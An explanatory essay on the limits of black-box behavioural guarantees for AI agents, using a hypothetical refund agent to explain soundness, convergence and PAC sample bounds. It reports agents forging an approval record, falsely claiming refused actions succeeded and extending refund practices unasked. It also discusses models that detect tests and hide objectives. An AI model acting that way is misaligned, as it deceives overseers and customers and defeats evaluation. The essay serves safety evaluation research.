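# What a behavioural model of an opaque AI system can and cannot guarantee

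## Behavioural models, opaque systems and the parts of a guarantee

A behavioural model of an AI system is a description that an observer builds only from the system's inputs and outputs. The observer might be a regulator, an outside auditor or the company that trained the system. Engineers call this a black-box approach, which *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) defines as working without access to the internal implementation. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) build such models of AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. They record an agent's runs, sort the recorded steps into broader categories and fit a model to the result.

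An opaque system is one whose internal workings the evaluator cannot read or cannot interpret. A neural network is still opaque to someone who has every number inside it but cannot tell what the numbers compute. People want behavioural models of such systems to support guarantees, which are claims that extend beyond the runs anyone has observed. An evaluator can ask whether such a claim is true of the system (soundness), whether it catches everything of its kind (completeness) and whether more observation would bring the model closer to the truth (convergence). The claim must first be stated fully enough to assess.

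### A refund agent

Companies already let AI agents refund customers. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes agents that process refunds without human intervention. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* that Amazon's agent hands a case to a person only if the refund exceeds limits the company has approved in advance or the case needs human judgement.

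A hypothetical shop uses an agent of this sort to talk to customers, look up orders and issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. For larger refunds, the agent must first get approval from a member of staff. The unsafe event is a refund above $200 without that prior approval. Before launch, evaluators run 3,000 test conversations against a simulated payment system and find no unsafe events. What can they conclude from this result?

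A guarantee that an agent acts only with approval depends partly on how evaluators count approvals. "Approved" has to refer to something a person did, because an agent can write a false record. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents break rules during ordinary office work, the model Muse Glimmer 30B added a false note that the chief financial officer had approved a regulatory return by email, then submitted the return. An evaluator who only searched the file for a missing approval would have found nothing wrong.

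The evaluators should also count payment orders that the agent sends, even if no money moves. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, put a gateway between 19 AI models and simulated business software. The gateway blocked and logged every attempted change, and the researchers graded each attempt as if it had succeeded. They found a wrong action or a wrong statement in 918 of the 2,304 answered runs (40%). The most common errors were false claims about what the model had done or what the records showed, typically when a model told a customer that a refused change had gone through. The agent's own account of a conversation is therefore poor evidence of what it did, and in the refund case the evaluators read the payment log instead.

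### Three kinds of behavioural model

The evaluators could turn their 3,000 conversations into several quite different objects.

The most detailed of these models is a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with a rule for each state that fixes what happens on each input. For the refund agent, the states might be "no request yet", "large request, no approval", "approved" and "paid", and the evaluators would look for any route to "paid" that skips "approved". A learning algorithm builds the machine by sending sequences of inputs and recording the outputs. When two histories lead to different responses to the same later inputs, it puts them in separate states. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of learning on 77 models of real protocol implementations and controllers. The method is good at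 finding bugs, but they warn that nobody can be sure a learned machine is correct without strong and typically unrealistic assumptions, such as a known limit on the number of states. Their machines are also deterministic, with one fixed response to each input in each state, whereas language models often respond differently to the same input.

A Markov chain handles that variation by assigning a probability to each move between states. It assumes that the next move depends only on the current state. In the simplest case, an evaluator estimates each probability by counting observed moves. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household agent that starts in the kitchen with the stove off. The stove came on in 31 of 184 observed moves from that state, so the chain records a probability of 16.85%. A chain for the refund agent would record how often a large request leads to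 a call for approval, a refusal or a payment.

The simplest model is a failure-rate estimate, which here is based only on zero violations in 3,000 conversations. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a number of this kind, the share of tasks without a violation, as one of twelve measures. They object to relying on an average alone, because it cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random just as often. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs, but one fails every time on a tenth of the tasks and the other fails one time in ten on every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on a task, so the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. A shop that knew which tasks the first agent fails on could avoid giving it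 those tasks, but this would not help with the second agent, which is equally likely to fail on any task.

A single rate is also of little use for answering further questions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a hypothetical team that has measured a refund agent's success rate at 0.72 and wants to know what would happen if the agent had more steps or a backup search tool. The team cannot work this out from the rate, but it can make an estimate using a Markov chain fitted to the same runs, provided that the chain describes the agent well. In general, a richer model can be used to answer more questions, but it requires more assumptions about the system, each of which can be false. For example, using a Markov chain requires assuming that the agent has states, which is unnecessary for measuring its failure rate.

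### Why evaluators fall back on behaviour

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access to a model's outputs from white-box access to its weights, activations (the values computed inside it as it runs) and architecture, with grey-box access in between. Outside evaluators mostly have to rely on outputs because they rarely if ever receive the internals or the training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that AI firms are reluctant to grant such access, and at present the decision is largely theirs.

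Even black-box access can be limited. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), researchers often share a single connection with capped usage, and some testers now get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. More time would help, but testers still could not try every input. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, so results depend on the techniques an evaluator uses.

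In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) say that behavioural evidence can show that a model has some capability, or that a specified bias stays within bounds. It cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one. They want evaluators to have evidence from inside models, but they concede that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, is not yet mature enough to verify such claims on its own.

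Behavioural tests have merits besides being available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes black-box methods as simple and empirically strong, but criticises them for not explaining failures. A test may find a message that defeats a safeguard without showing which part of the model failed or how to repair it. This matters less for the refund agent than it might elsewhere, because the unsafe event is itself behaviour that the shop can see in a log.

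### Queries, traces and distributions

A query is one input that an evaluator gives the system to see how it responds. "My blender arrived broken and I want my $350 back" is a query to the refund agent.

A trace is the recorded sequence of states, actions or messages in one run. For the blender refund, it might consist of the customer's message, an order lookup, a request for approval, a staff member's consent and a payment of $350. What the trace includes depends on the recording equipment. Sadon and colleagues logged every call that an agent made to the business software, with its full arguments. If the staff member consented by telephone, such a log would miss it, and a proper refund would look like a violation.

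A distribution assigns a probability to each input that might occur. The test distribution describes the inputs in testing, and the deployment distribution describes those in real use. The two can differ a good deal. Evaluators who care about large refunds might request one in half of their test conversations, while only one in fifty of the shop's real customers does. Wang and Wei's method draws inputs uniformly by default, but an evaluator who knows the deployment distribution can use that instead. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) identifies the usually unstated premise that behaviour on the test distribution reliably predicts performance in deployment.

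Independent sampling means drawing each test input from the same distribution, regardless of earlier draws. Suppose instead that the evaluators wrote 30 customer stories and reworded each one 100 times. If the wording makes little difference to the agent, the resulting 3,000 conversations would provide something closer to 30 pieces of evidence.

An abstraction maps many concrete situations to a few model states and discards other details. Wang and Wei use a list of true-or-false questions. For the refund agent, three might be enough: is the request above the limit, has a member of staff approved it, and has the agent paid? Three questions give at most eight states, few enough to study thoroughly. However, these states don't distinguish a request for $201 from one for $20,000, or a polite customer from one who threatens to sue. If the agent gives in only to threats, evaluators will not see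 that pattern in the eight states, however many traces they collect.

### The five parts of a guarantee

A behavioural guarantee is a conditional sentence. If certain assumptions hold, then a property holds within a certain scope, up to a certain error and with a certain confidence. For the refund agent, with letters in place of numbers, it could run as follows:

> Suppose the evaluators drew the 3,000 conversations independently from the distribution of real customer conversations, and the agent and its tools stay as they were during the test. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, the agent has a probability of at most ε of paying above the limit without approval in a conversation drawn from that distribution over the next three months.

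The error, ε, is the rate of violations that the claim still allows. The confidence depends on δ, which limits how often evaluators using this kind of test would be misled because they drew an unrepresentative sample.

Wang and Wei's formal definition has much the same core. Write ψ for a property such as "the run never reaches an unsafe state", P(ψ) for its true probability and P̂(ψ) for the probability computed from the learned Markov chain. The chain is correct in their sense if

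Pr( |P̂(ψ) − P(ψ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability is over the random sampling of runs. Property, error and confidence are all in the formula. The other two parts sit in the text around it: the scope in the choice of input distribution, and the assumptions in the premise that the real agent is itself a Markov chain over the chosen states. A reader who copied out only the formula would lose both. Nor does the definition certify anything by itself. In their driving experiments Wang and Wei collected 30 traces per scenario, and they say plainly that this is far too few for formal certification.

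The guarantee needs each part. Without the error, the refund claim becomes "the agent never does this", but 3,000 clean conversations cannot distinguish an agent that never does it from one that does it once in a million. Without the confidence, the bound becomes a certainty, even though an unlucky sample could have missed every violation.

The scope is easier to leave out by accident. At a violation rate of one in 10,000 conversations, a shop that handles two million conversations a year should expect about 200 unapproved payments. Aviation regulators avoid confusion by including the unit in the target. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's figure of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The scope also defines which customers the claim covers. A rate measured on English-speaking customers in spring may not hold for the Christmas rush in another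 country.

Without a specific property, the guarantee becomes "the agent is safe", which the test did not examine. An agent that issues no unapproved refunds may still send one customer's address to another. It may also be useless. In Sadon and colleagues' benchmark, Nova Pro was among the four models with the lowest violation rates, yet it did its task correctly in only 30 of 123 runs.

Removing the assumptions from a guarantee does the most damage, because the sentence still looks complete but is no longer conditional. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states that repeated trials must be independent and that the probabilities of moving between states must stay the same from one step of a run to the next. It also includes statistical checks that can show when recorded runs do not fit the chain. Evaluators can check some assumptions this way, using traces they already have, but they cannot establish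 from test traces alone that the agent will treat real customers as it treated the simulated ones.

### What the 3,000 conversations leave open

The shop's evaluators can say, with almost no assumptions, that the agent sent no unapproved payment above $200 in these 3,000 conversations. This claim covers only past behaviour, and it is only as reliable as the log. The evaluators should also report how many of the conversations could have produced a violation. If only 60 customers asked for more than $200, the other 2,940 conversations provide little evidence about how the agent handles large requests.

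They can infer a rate for future customers from this only if the assumptions in the conditional sentence hold. Several kinds of system would violate those assumptions.

A system is nonstationary if its response to the same input changes over time. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents that keep memories, includes a case that fits the shop, in which an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and extends the practice to customers who signed for their goods. A system is context-sensitive if its response depends on circumstances that the model does not record, such as the threat to sue that the abstraction above left out. A system is strategically inconsistent if it answers equivalent queries differently depending on how it expects the answers to be used. The refund agent would be strategically inconsistent if it asked for approval when it expected its answers to decide whether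 the shop would launch it, but not otherwise. A system can do this if it can tell a test from real use, and Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that models increasingly show that ability and adapt their responses accordingly.

A cooperative subject is a system whose answers do not depend on who is asking, when, or why. Because all 3,000 traces come from tests, they cannot establish that the refund agent is a cooperative subject, though they could show that it isn't, for instance if its answers drifted between the first and last weeks of testing.

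## Soundness, completeness and convergence

Software researchers use the words "sound" and "complete" to describe how far people can trust a method's results, but different fields use them in opposite senses. Suppose the shop reviews 1,000 of the refund agent's conversations, ten of which contain an unapproved payment. One checking program flags 40 conversations, including all ten violations, and a second flags only six, all of them real violations. Some fields would call the first program sound because it missed no violations, while others would call the second sound because it raised no false alarms.

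Xie, Naik and colleagues (2005), in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, define soundness in bug detection as the ability to detect every error of a certain class. The coding standard of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) instead calls a tool complete if it misses no violation and sound if it raises no false alarms. The abstract of a talk at SPLASH (2016), a programming conference, links the difference to the kind of tool. It says people typically call a static analysis, which examines code without running it, sound if it catches all bugs, but call a dynamic analysis, which runs the program, sound if it warns only of true bugs.

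The word "sound" comes from logic, where, as Xie and colleagues explain, a system is sound if it proves only valid arguments. Both later uses fit this definition once we specify what counts as the method's assertion. For the first program, the assertion is that the 960 conversations it didn't flag are clean, and all of them are. For the second, it is that six conversations contain violations, and all six do. Each program is therefore sound for its own assertion. A method is complete if it finds or proves everything that is true of the stated kind. The first program is complete for violations, but the second is not, because it missed four.

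Conformance testing, in which engineers run a suite of tests to see whether a system matches a reference model, uses a third set of terms. A suite is sound if every correct system passes it, and exhaustive if every incorrect system fails it. Sachtleben and Peleska (2021), in *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models*, call a suite complete if it is both. Their suites are complete only for systems with at most m internal states, and the tester has to assume the value of m.

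### Over-approximation and under-approximation

A model over-approximates a system if it includes every behaviour the system can produce, and perhaps others. It under-approximates the system if it includes only behaviours the system can produce, though perhaps not all of them.

Sachtleben and Peleska's example is a card reader in a shop. For small payments, their model lets the reader either ask for a PIN or skip it. A real reader that always asks for the PIN does less than the model allows, so in this respect the model over-approximates it. Write L(I) for the set of input-output sequences that the real system can produce and L(M) for the set that the model allows. The model contains the system if

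L(I) ⊆ L(M).

If every sequence in L(I) is also in L(M), and no sequence in L(M) is unsafe, then no sequence in L(I) is unsafe. Engineers can therefore prove a safety property on the model and assert it of the system. The argument fails if the system can produce even one sequence that the model lacks, because that sequence might be unsafe.

Over-approximation can cause false alarms. If a model of the refund agent allows an unapproved payment, the agent may still never make one. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* explains that an over-approximate analysis may report bugs that do not exist but misses none, while an under-approximate analysis, such as ordinary testing, reports only real bugs but may miss some. Containment also does not guarantee that the agent is useful, since an agent that refused every refund would fit inside any model that allows refusals.

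Even people who can read the code rarely get full containment. *In Defense of Soundiness* defines a sound program analysis as one that models all possible executions. According to the paper, every known realistic tool for analysing whole programs deliberately leaves some out. For example, JavaScript's eval command runs a piece of text as code, and a practical tool may treat eval as doing nothing unless it can determine the text in advance. Modelling everything eval might do would produce so many false alarms that the tool would be useless. The paper accepts this compromise but asks researchers to state clearly what they have left out.

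A model learned from samples is usually neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation. It lacks any behaviour the sample missed. For example, if no test customer threatened to sue, the model has no step for that threat, and a proof that the model never reaches an unapproved payment does not cover that case. The model may also contain sequences that the system never produces, because a learning algorithm generalises by treating different histories as the same state.

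Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021), in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]*, measured how much random sampling misses. They ran small control programs with a handful of states, such as a traffic light and an automatic transmission, on a million random inputs each. Their learning tool crashed on seven of the programs. For half of the others, the learned model still lacked some of the program's behaviour.

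Jeppu and colleagues also show how to find the steps that a learned machine is missing. They write a condition for each of the machine's states: whenever the program is in a situation that leads into that state, its next step must match one of the machine's steps out of it. A model checker, a tool that proves statements about code, tests each condition against the program. If a condition fails, the checker returns the missing step, and the learner adds it to the traces and tries again. Once every condition holds, the machine provably contains everything the program can do, as far as the recorded variables show. For the automatic transmission, the model learned from random inputs met only 20% of its conditions, while the full method met all of them after six rounds and about an hour.

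The checker sometimes returns a step from a situation that the program can never reach. When Jeppu and colleagues cannot rule such a step out, they keep it. This errs on the safe side, because the model becomes less accurate but containment still holds.

The model checker does all of this by analysing the program's code. An evaluator who has only the refund agent's outputs cannot run that check, and can only build the kind of model that random sampling produces.

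### One violation against many clean runs

"The agent never pays more than $200 without approval" is a universal claim, so one real violation refutes it. In *Program analysis*, Bruni and Gori (2024) teach a formal version of this, taken from the computer scientist Peter O'Hearn. If someone can derive that a program reaches a state that a specification rules out, the program does not meet that specification.

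The refutation does not depend on why the agent broke the rule. The agent may have misread the amount, given in to an angry customer, or broken the rule on purpose to look less capable than it is, but in each case the money left the account without approval.

The violation must come from the system, though, not just from a model of it. A learned model may contain a path to an unapproved payment only because of how the learner generalised, so the evaluators should replay that path on the agent. Godefroid (2005), in *The soundness of bugs is what matters*, argues that most verification research should concentrate on bugs that can occur, and that testing remains important because it finds them. A language model's responses vary, so the replay may not reproduce the violation the first time. Reproducing it helps to rule out a fault in the log, but if the log is reliable, one recorded violation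 by the agent is enough, even if the agent behaves well in the next ten attempts.

A single violation disproves the claim that a system never breaks a rule, but it is compatible with the claim that the system breaks it at most once in 1,000 conversations. If the claim covers only conversations with real customers, a violation in a test counts against it only if a real customer could have had the same conversation.

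Runs without failures are much weaker evidence for a universal claim. Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1976 that testing can show the presence of bugs but is hopeless for showing their absence (included in Bruni and Gori's course material). Xie and colleagues call analyses that run the program "unsound almost by definition", because their results depend on which cases the tests cover.

Three refund agents could behave differently in use but produce the same 3,000 clean conversations in testing. The first never makes an unapproved payment. The second makes one whenever a customer mentions a lawyer, but no test customer does. The third makes them freely except when it detects a test, and it recognises every test. These agents belong to one indistinguishability class, the set of systems that would all produce the same observations under a given test. To rule out the second agent, the evaluators need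 an assumption about how well their test conversations represent real ones. That assumption doesn't rule out the third, which could detect a test even if the test customers said exactly what real customers say. To rule out the third, the evaluators have to assume that the agent they are testing does not treat tests differently.

### Four senses of convergence

Perhaps the evaluators could keep observing the system. A model converges if it approaches the system's actual behaviour as observations accumulate, but theorists use the term in several senses.

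The oldest sense comes from a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold (abstract reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography). Gold asked when a learner can identify an unknown language, meaning a set of strings, from examples. The learner guesses the language after each example. A class of languages is learnable, or identifiable in the limit, if there is an algorithm whose guesses, for every language in the class, are all the same and correct after some finite time. Gold set no limit on how long this may take.

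A learner can succeed in this sense without knowing that it has. Suppose an evaluator wants to list every kind of action the refund agent takes, and always guesses that the list so far is complete. The agent looks up an order on day 1, pays a refund on day 2, asks for approval on day 5 and emails a customer on day 40. If the agent takes only these four kinds of action, the guess is correct from day 40 onwards and never changes again. But the evaluator would have the same records on day 40 if the agent were going to delete an order on day 400. A guess that has stayed the same for a while may also be wrong, as it was from day 5 to day 39, when the list didn't yet include emailing a customer.

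Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, proves that this rule works for any finite set. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* also notes that the learner stabilises but cannot announce that it has finished. Shafer's proof assumes a fair presentation, in which every member of the set eventually appears. If the agent deletes orders only after the evaluator has stopped watching, the evaluator's guess settles on the wrong list.

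Gold proved that if the candidates include every finite set and at least one infinite set, no algorithm can identify all of them from positive examples. Shafer's proof starts with a learner that can identify the infinite set. At some point, the learner must have seen enough examples that no further examples from the infinite set would change its guess. Otherwise, an opponent could present the whole set while repeatedly slipping in examples that change the guess, and the learner would never settle. Now suppose that the true set contains only the examples seen up to that point, and that the learner sees them repeated for ever. These examples all belong to the infinite set too, so the learner keeps guessing that set and never identifies the true one.

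Gold's result matters for behavioural models because it covers the regular languages, the sets of strings that finite-state machines can produce (*Language generation in the limit*, 2024). An evaluator who passively collects traces, knowing only that some finite-state machine produced them, cannot be sure of ever finding the right machine.

The evaluator is better off with evidence of what the agent doesn't do. Gold also considered an informant, a source that eventually presents every string, labelled as in or out of the language. A learner can then reach the right candidate by going through the candidates in a fixed order and keeping the first one that fits all the evidence so far, because the evidence will eventually contradict each wrong one. If a system always gives the same response to a given input, querying it provides this kind of evidence, since the observed response rules out all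 others for that input. But the learner can never confirm that it has reached the right candidate.

In a second sense, a model converges at a known rate. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning lets evaluators calculate in advance how many independent observations they need for a given error and confidence, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find the exact model.

Both senses usually assume that the right model, or one close to it, is among the candidates. If it isn't, the model is misspecified, and more data leads only to the best of the wrong models. Suppose the agent always refuses an unapproved refund the first time a customer asks and always pays the second time, and every test customer asks twice. An evaluator fits a Markov chain that doesn't record how often the customer has asked. Half of all requests end in payment, so the chain converges on a 50% probability of payment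 per request, however many conversations it is fitted to. It predicts that 50% of customers who ask once and 75% of those who ask twice will get an unapproved refund. The true figures are 0% and 100%.

The last sense does not assume a fixed target. Regret is a learner's total error minus that of a benchmark, such as the best single prediction in hindsight. A learner does well if its average regret shrinks towards zero. Online learning theory, which uses this measure, doesn't require the data to come from a fixed distribution. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* describes the theory's proofs as allowing for an adversary.

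However, a poor model can have low regret. Suppose the agent asks for approval on odd days but not on even days, and an evaluator predicts every day that it will ask. The evaluator is wrong half the time, but so is the best fixed prediction, so the regret is zero. Theorists also use stricter benchmarks whose prediction may change a limited number of times, which suits a system that shifts occasionally. Low regret still only means that the evaluator did about as well as the benchmark.

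### A sound model that is false of the system

Suppose the shop's evaluators have a model that provably contains everything the refund agent does, even though sampling cannot give them one. The model uses the same three questions as the earlier abstraction, about the limit, approval and payment. In the model, a payment above the limit can occur only if the answer about approval is already yes.

A customer then complains about two things in one conversation, a $250 blender and a $900 television. A member of staff approves the refund for the blender. The abstraction keeps one answer per conversation, so it records a yes. The agent then refunds the television. The model allows this sequence of large request, approval and payment, even though nobody approved the $900 refund.

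The model is sound for the claim "the agent never pays a large refund before someone has approved a large refund in that conversation", but the shop wanted to know whether the agent ever pays a large refund that nobody approved. The evaluators mistook the first claim for the second, and neither more traces nor a better model checker would reveal the mistake. They could fix the abstraction by tracking whether staff have approved this particular payment, but someone has to notice the problem first, most likely by reading full conversations.

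Something similar happened to a program with a formal proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of zlib, a data-compression library, that its developers had verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. jmason.ie's post of the same name (2026) quotes the finding that the verified code itself had no memory errors in 105 million executions. The fuzzing did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. It was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that anyone who uses a Lean program also has to run.

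Lean has also had a failure of soundness in the logician's sense, meaning that it accepted a false proof. According to Openwall (2026), someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, on July 25, 2026. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepted it, and so did a separate checker. Three days later a programmer traced the error to a bug in the kernel. The remedy was to fix the kernel, which would not have helped with zlib, where the overflow was in code that the proof did not cover.

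## Probably approximately correct learning

A learner of the kind Gold studied may take any length of time to find the right model, and nothing indicates when it has found it. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) requires only that the model be approximately right, and allows the learner to occasionally fail altogether. Under these weaker requirements, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

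Valiant's learner tries to find a rule that sorts inputs into two groups. For the refund agent, the rule might separate conversations in which the agent pays more than $200 without approval from those in which it does not. The learner sees examples drawn at random from a fixed distribution that it does not know. A class of rules is learnable if some algorithm can find, with high probability, a close match for every rule in the class under every distribution of examples. The algorithm's running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem size and of the accuracy required.

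Valiant used one number, h, for two purposes: the error had to be at most 1/h, and so did the chance that the learner failed. He remarked that separate numbers would be more precise, and later theorists write ε and δ. Let c be the true rule and g the learned one. The error of g is the probability that the two disagree on a new input x:

err(g) = Pr( g(x) ≠ c(x) ).

The learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if

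Pr( err(g) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The parameter ε is the largest share of new conversations, drawn from the same distribution as the examples, that g may get wrong. δ applies to whole samples. If many evaluators each drew their own set of conversations and ran the same learner, we would expect at most a share δ of them to get a rule whose error exceeds ε.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose that the class H contains finitely many rules, including the true one, and that the learner picks any rule that agrees with all m examples. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them agrees with the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this to at most δ and taking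 logarithms gives

m ≥ (1/ε)( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, a sample of that size eliminates every bad rule, in which case any rule the learner picks is good enough.

The shop's 3,000 clean conversations are the simplest case. The evaluators fixed a single rule before the test, "the agent never makes an unapproved payment", so |H| is 1 and ln|H| is zero. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, and dividing by 3,000 gives ε of about 0.001. If all the premises hold, the evaluators can claim with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the rule in at most about 0.1% of conversations, which could still mean about 1,000 in a million.

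Learning a whole machine takes far more data. Suppose the evaluators want a finite-state machine that predicts which conversations contain a violation, with 20 states and ten kinds of input. For each state and input the machine needs a next state, which makes 20^200 possible tables. Each state also carries a mark for "violation" or "no violation", which multiplies the count by 2^20. So

ln|H| = 200 ln 20 + 20 ln 2 ≈ 599 + 14 = 613.

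With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the evaluators need about 616,000 conversations. If they fitted such a machine to only 3,000 conversations, the same formula would give an error bound of about 21%.

Extra confidence requires little extra data. Cutting δ from 5% to one in ten billion raises the requirement from 616,000 conversations to only 636,000, whereas halving ε doubles it. Evaluators can also fit the machine to whatever data they have and then test it on 3,000 fresh conversations. A perfect score bounds its error at about 0.1% with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the class, because they are testing a single rule. But they have no guarantee beforehand that the machine will get a perfect score.

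A machine with low error can also miss every violation the evaluators care about. If the agent breaks the rule in one conversation in 2,000, a machine that never predicts a violation is wrong only 0.05% of the time, which is below the 0.1% allowed by ε = 0.001. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* avoids this with a stricter definition, under which the learned rule must have an error below ε among the violations and, separately, among the other cases. To meet it, the shop's evaluators would need violations to learn from, and they have found none.

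### What δ does not measure

Setting δ = 0.05 means that an unsafe agent has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that an agent with a clean record is unsafe can be much higher, because it also depends on how common unsafe agents were before testing. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 agents on 3,000 conversations each. Ten of them never make an unapproved payment, and the other 990 make one in every 1,000 conversations on average, just over the bound. Each of the 990 has about a 5% chance of a clean test, so about 49 of them pass, along with the ten that never make one. The test passes only 5% of the unsafe agents, as promised, but 83% of the 59 agents with clean records exceed the bound.

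Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, take this second route. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no view at all, they calculate that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of

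t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failure. With conversations in place of hours, the refund agent has a 50% chance of getting through its next 3,000 conversations without a violation, and a 0.3% chance of getting through the next million. This is a direct answer to the question the shop is likely to ask, but it depends on a prior that another observer may not share.

### Certificates for programs and physical systems

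Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015), in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, used PAC learning to check programs for failed assertions, which are conditions the programmer expects always to hold. They describe each run of a program as a string of 0s and 1s that records which way it went at each branch. Their tool learns a finite-state machine for the strings the program can produce, and compares it with a second machine, built from the code, for the strings that would lead to a failed assertion. If the two machines have a string in common, the tool checks whether the program can run that way. If it can, the tool has found a bug, and if it can't, the tool corrects the learned machine. Once the machines have no strings in common, the tool samples new runs and checks whether the learned machine lacks any of them.

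Chen and colleagues use δ for the confidence itself. With δ as the chance of failure instead, the i-th machine that the tool tests in this way needs

(1/ε)( ln(1/δ) + i ln 2 )

samples without a mismatch. The size of the class does not appear, because the samples are fresh. The term i ln 2 covers the risk that one of many wrong machines passes by luck: the i-th machine may use up only δ/2^i of the permitted failures, and these shares never add up to more than δ.

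The tool was tested on 24 programs, eight of which had bugs, with an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 90%. With the best of five learning algorithms, it found bugs in six of the eight but certified the other two. It certified 15 of the 16 correct programs and ran out of time on the other.

Those two results are compatible with the certificate, which covers only the runs that the testing tool generates. Chen and colleagues guarantee, with 90% confidence, that running the same tool again with the same settings would have less than a 10% chance of finding an error. The tool's runs differ from a user's because it deliberately flips branches to reach unusual paths, some of which random inputs would almost never reach. For example, random inputs have a 2^−128 chance of taking a branch that requires two 64-bit numbers to both be zero. A bug that the tool cannot find does not affect the certificate,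 even if users often encounter it. In a separate trial, the tool on its own found no bug in two of the eight faulty programs before time ran out.

This method also needs the program's code. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, work from observations alone. They study systems whose state changes continuously over a fixed period, such as a moving vehicle. They draw starting conditions and moments in time at random, record the system's state, and fit a formula with a margin around it that covers the recorded states. The general result behind their method is that, with N independent samples and k quantities to fit, at most a share ε of all cases falls outside the band, with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

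ε ≥ (2/N)( ln(1/δ) + k ).

The number of fitted quantities takes the place of the ln|H| term used for a finite class. With 20 fitted quantities, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the evaluators would need about 46,000 samples.

If the band avoids every unsafe state, evaluators can certify that the real system does too, except in at most a share ε of cases. The evaluators choose the distribution that defines this share. Xue and colleagues use a uniform distribution for illustration, which gives a starting condition that drivers meet every day no more weight than one they never meet. The certificate covers only the period observed and assumes sensors without noise, an assumption that Xue and colleagues concede may be too ideal in practice.

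### Very low failure rates

Because the number of samples grows as 1/ε, testing becomes hopeless for some targets. Two papers from 1993 worked out how quickly this happens. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

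10 / −ln(1 − 10^−9) ≈ 10^10 hours.

One copy of such a system would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. A reliable estimate would also require more than one failure.

They also considered whether testers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate from the improvement. For one program in their data, the trend reached the target only after testers had removed 23 bugs, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

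Redundancy can make failures much rarer, but the calculation assumes that the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program, each of which fails once in a million executions, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, that happens about three times in 10^12 executions. At one execution a second, the chance of failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1%. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A shop that had three language models vote on each refund would likewise have to justify assuming that the models fail independently.

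Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit from their Bayesian formula. An observer with no prior view who wants an even chance that a system will run for 10^9 hours without failure must first watch it run that long without failing. Stronger prior beliefs reduce the testing needed, but only because the observer already believes the conclusion. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. The standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

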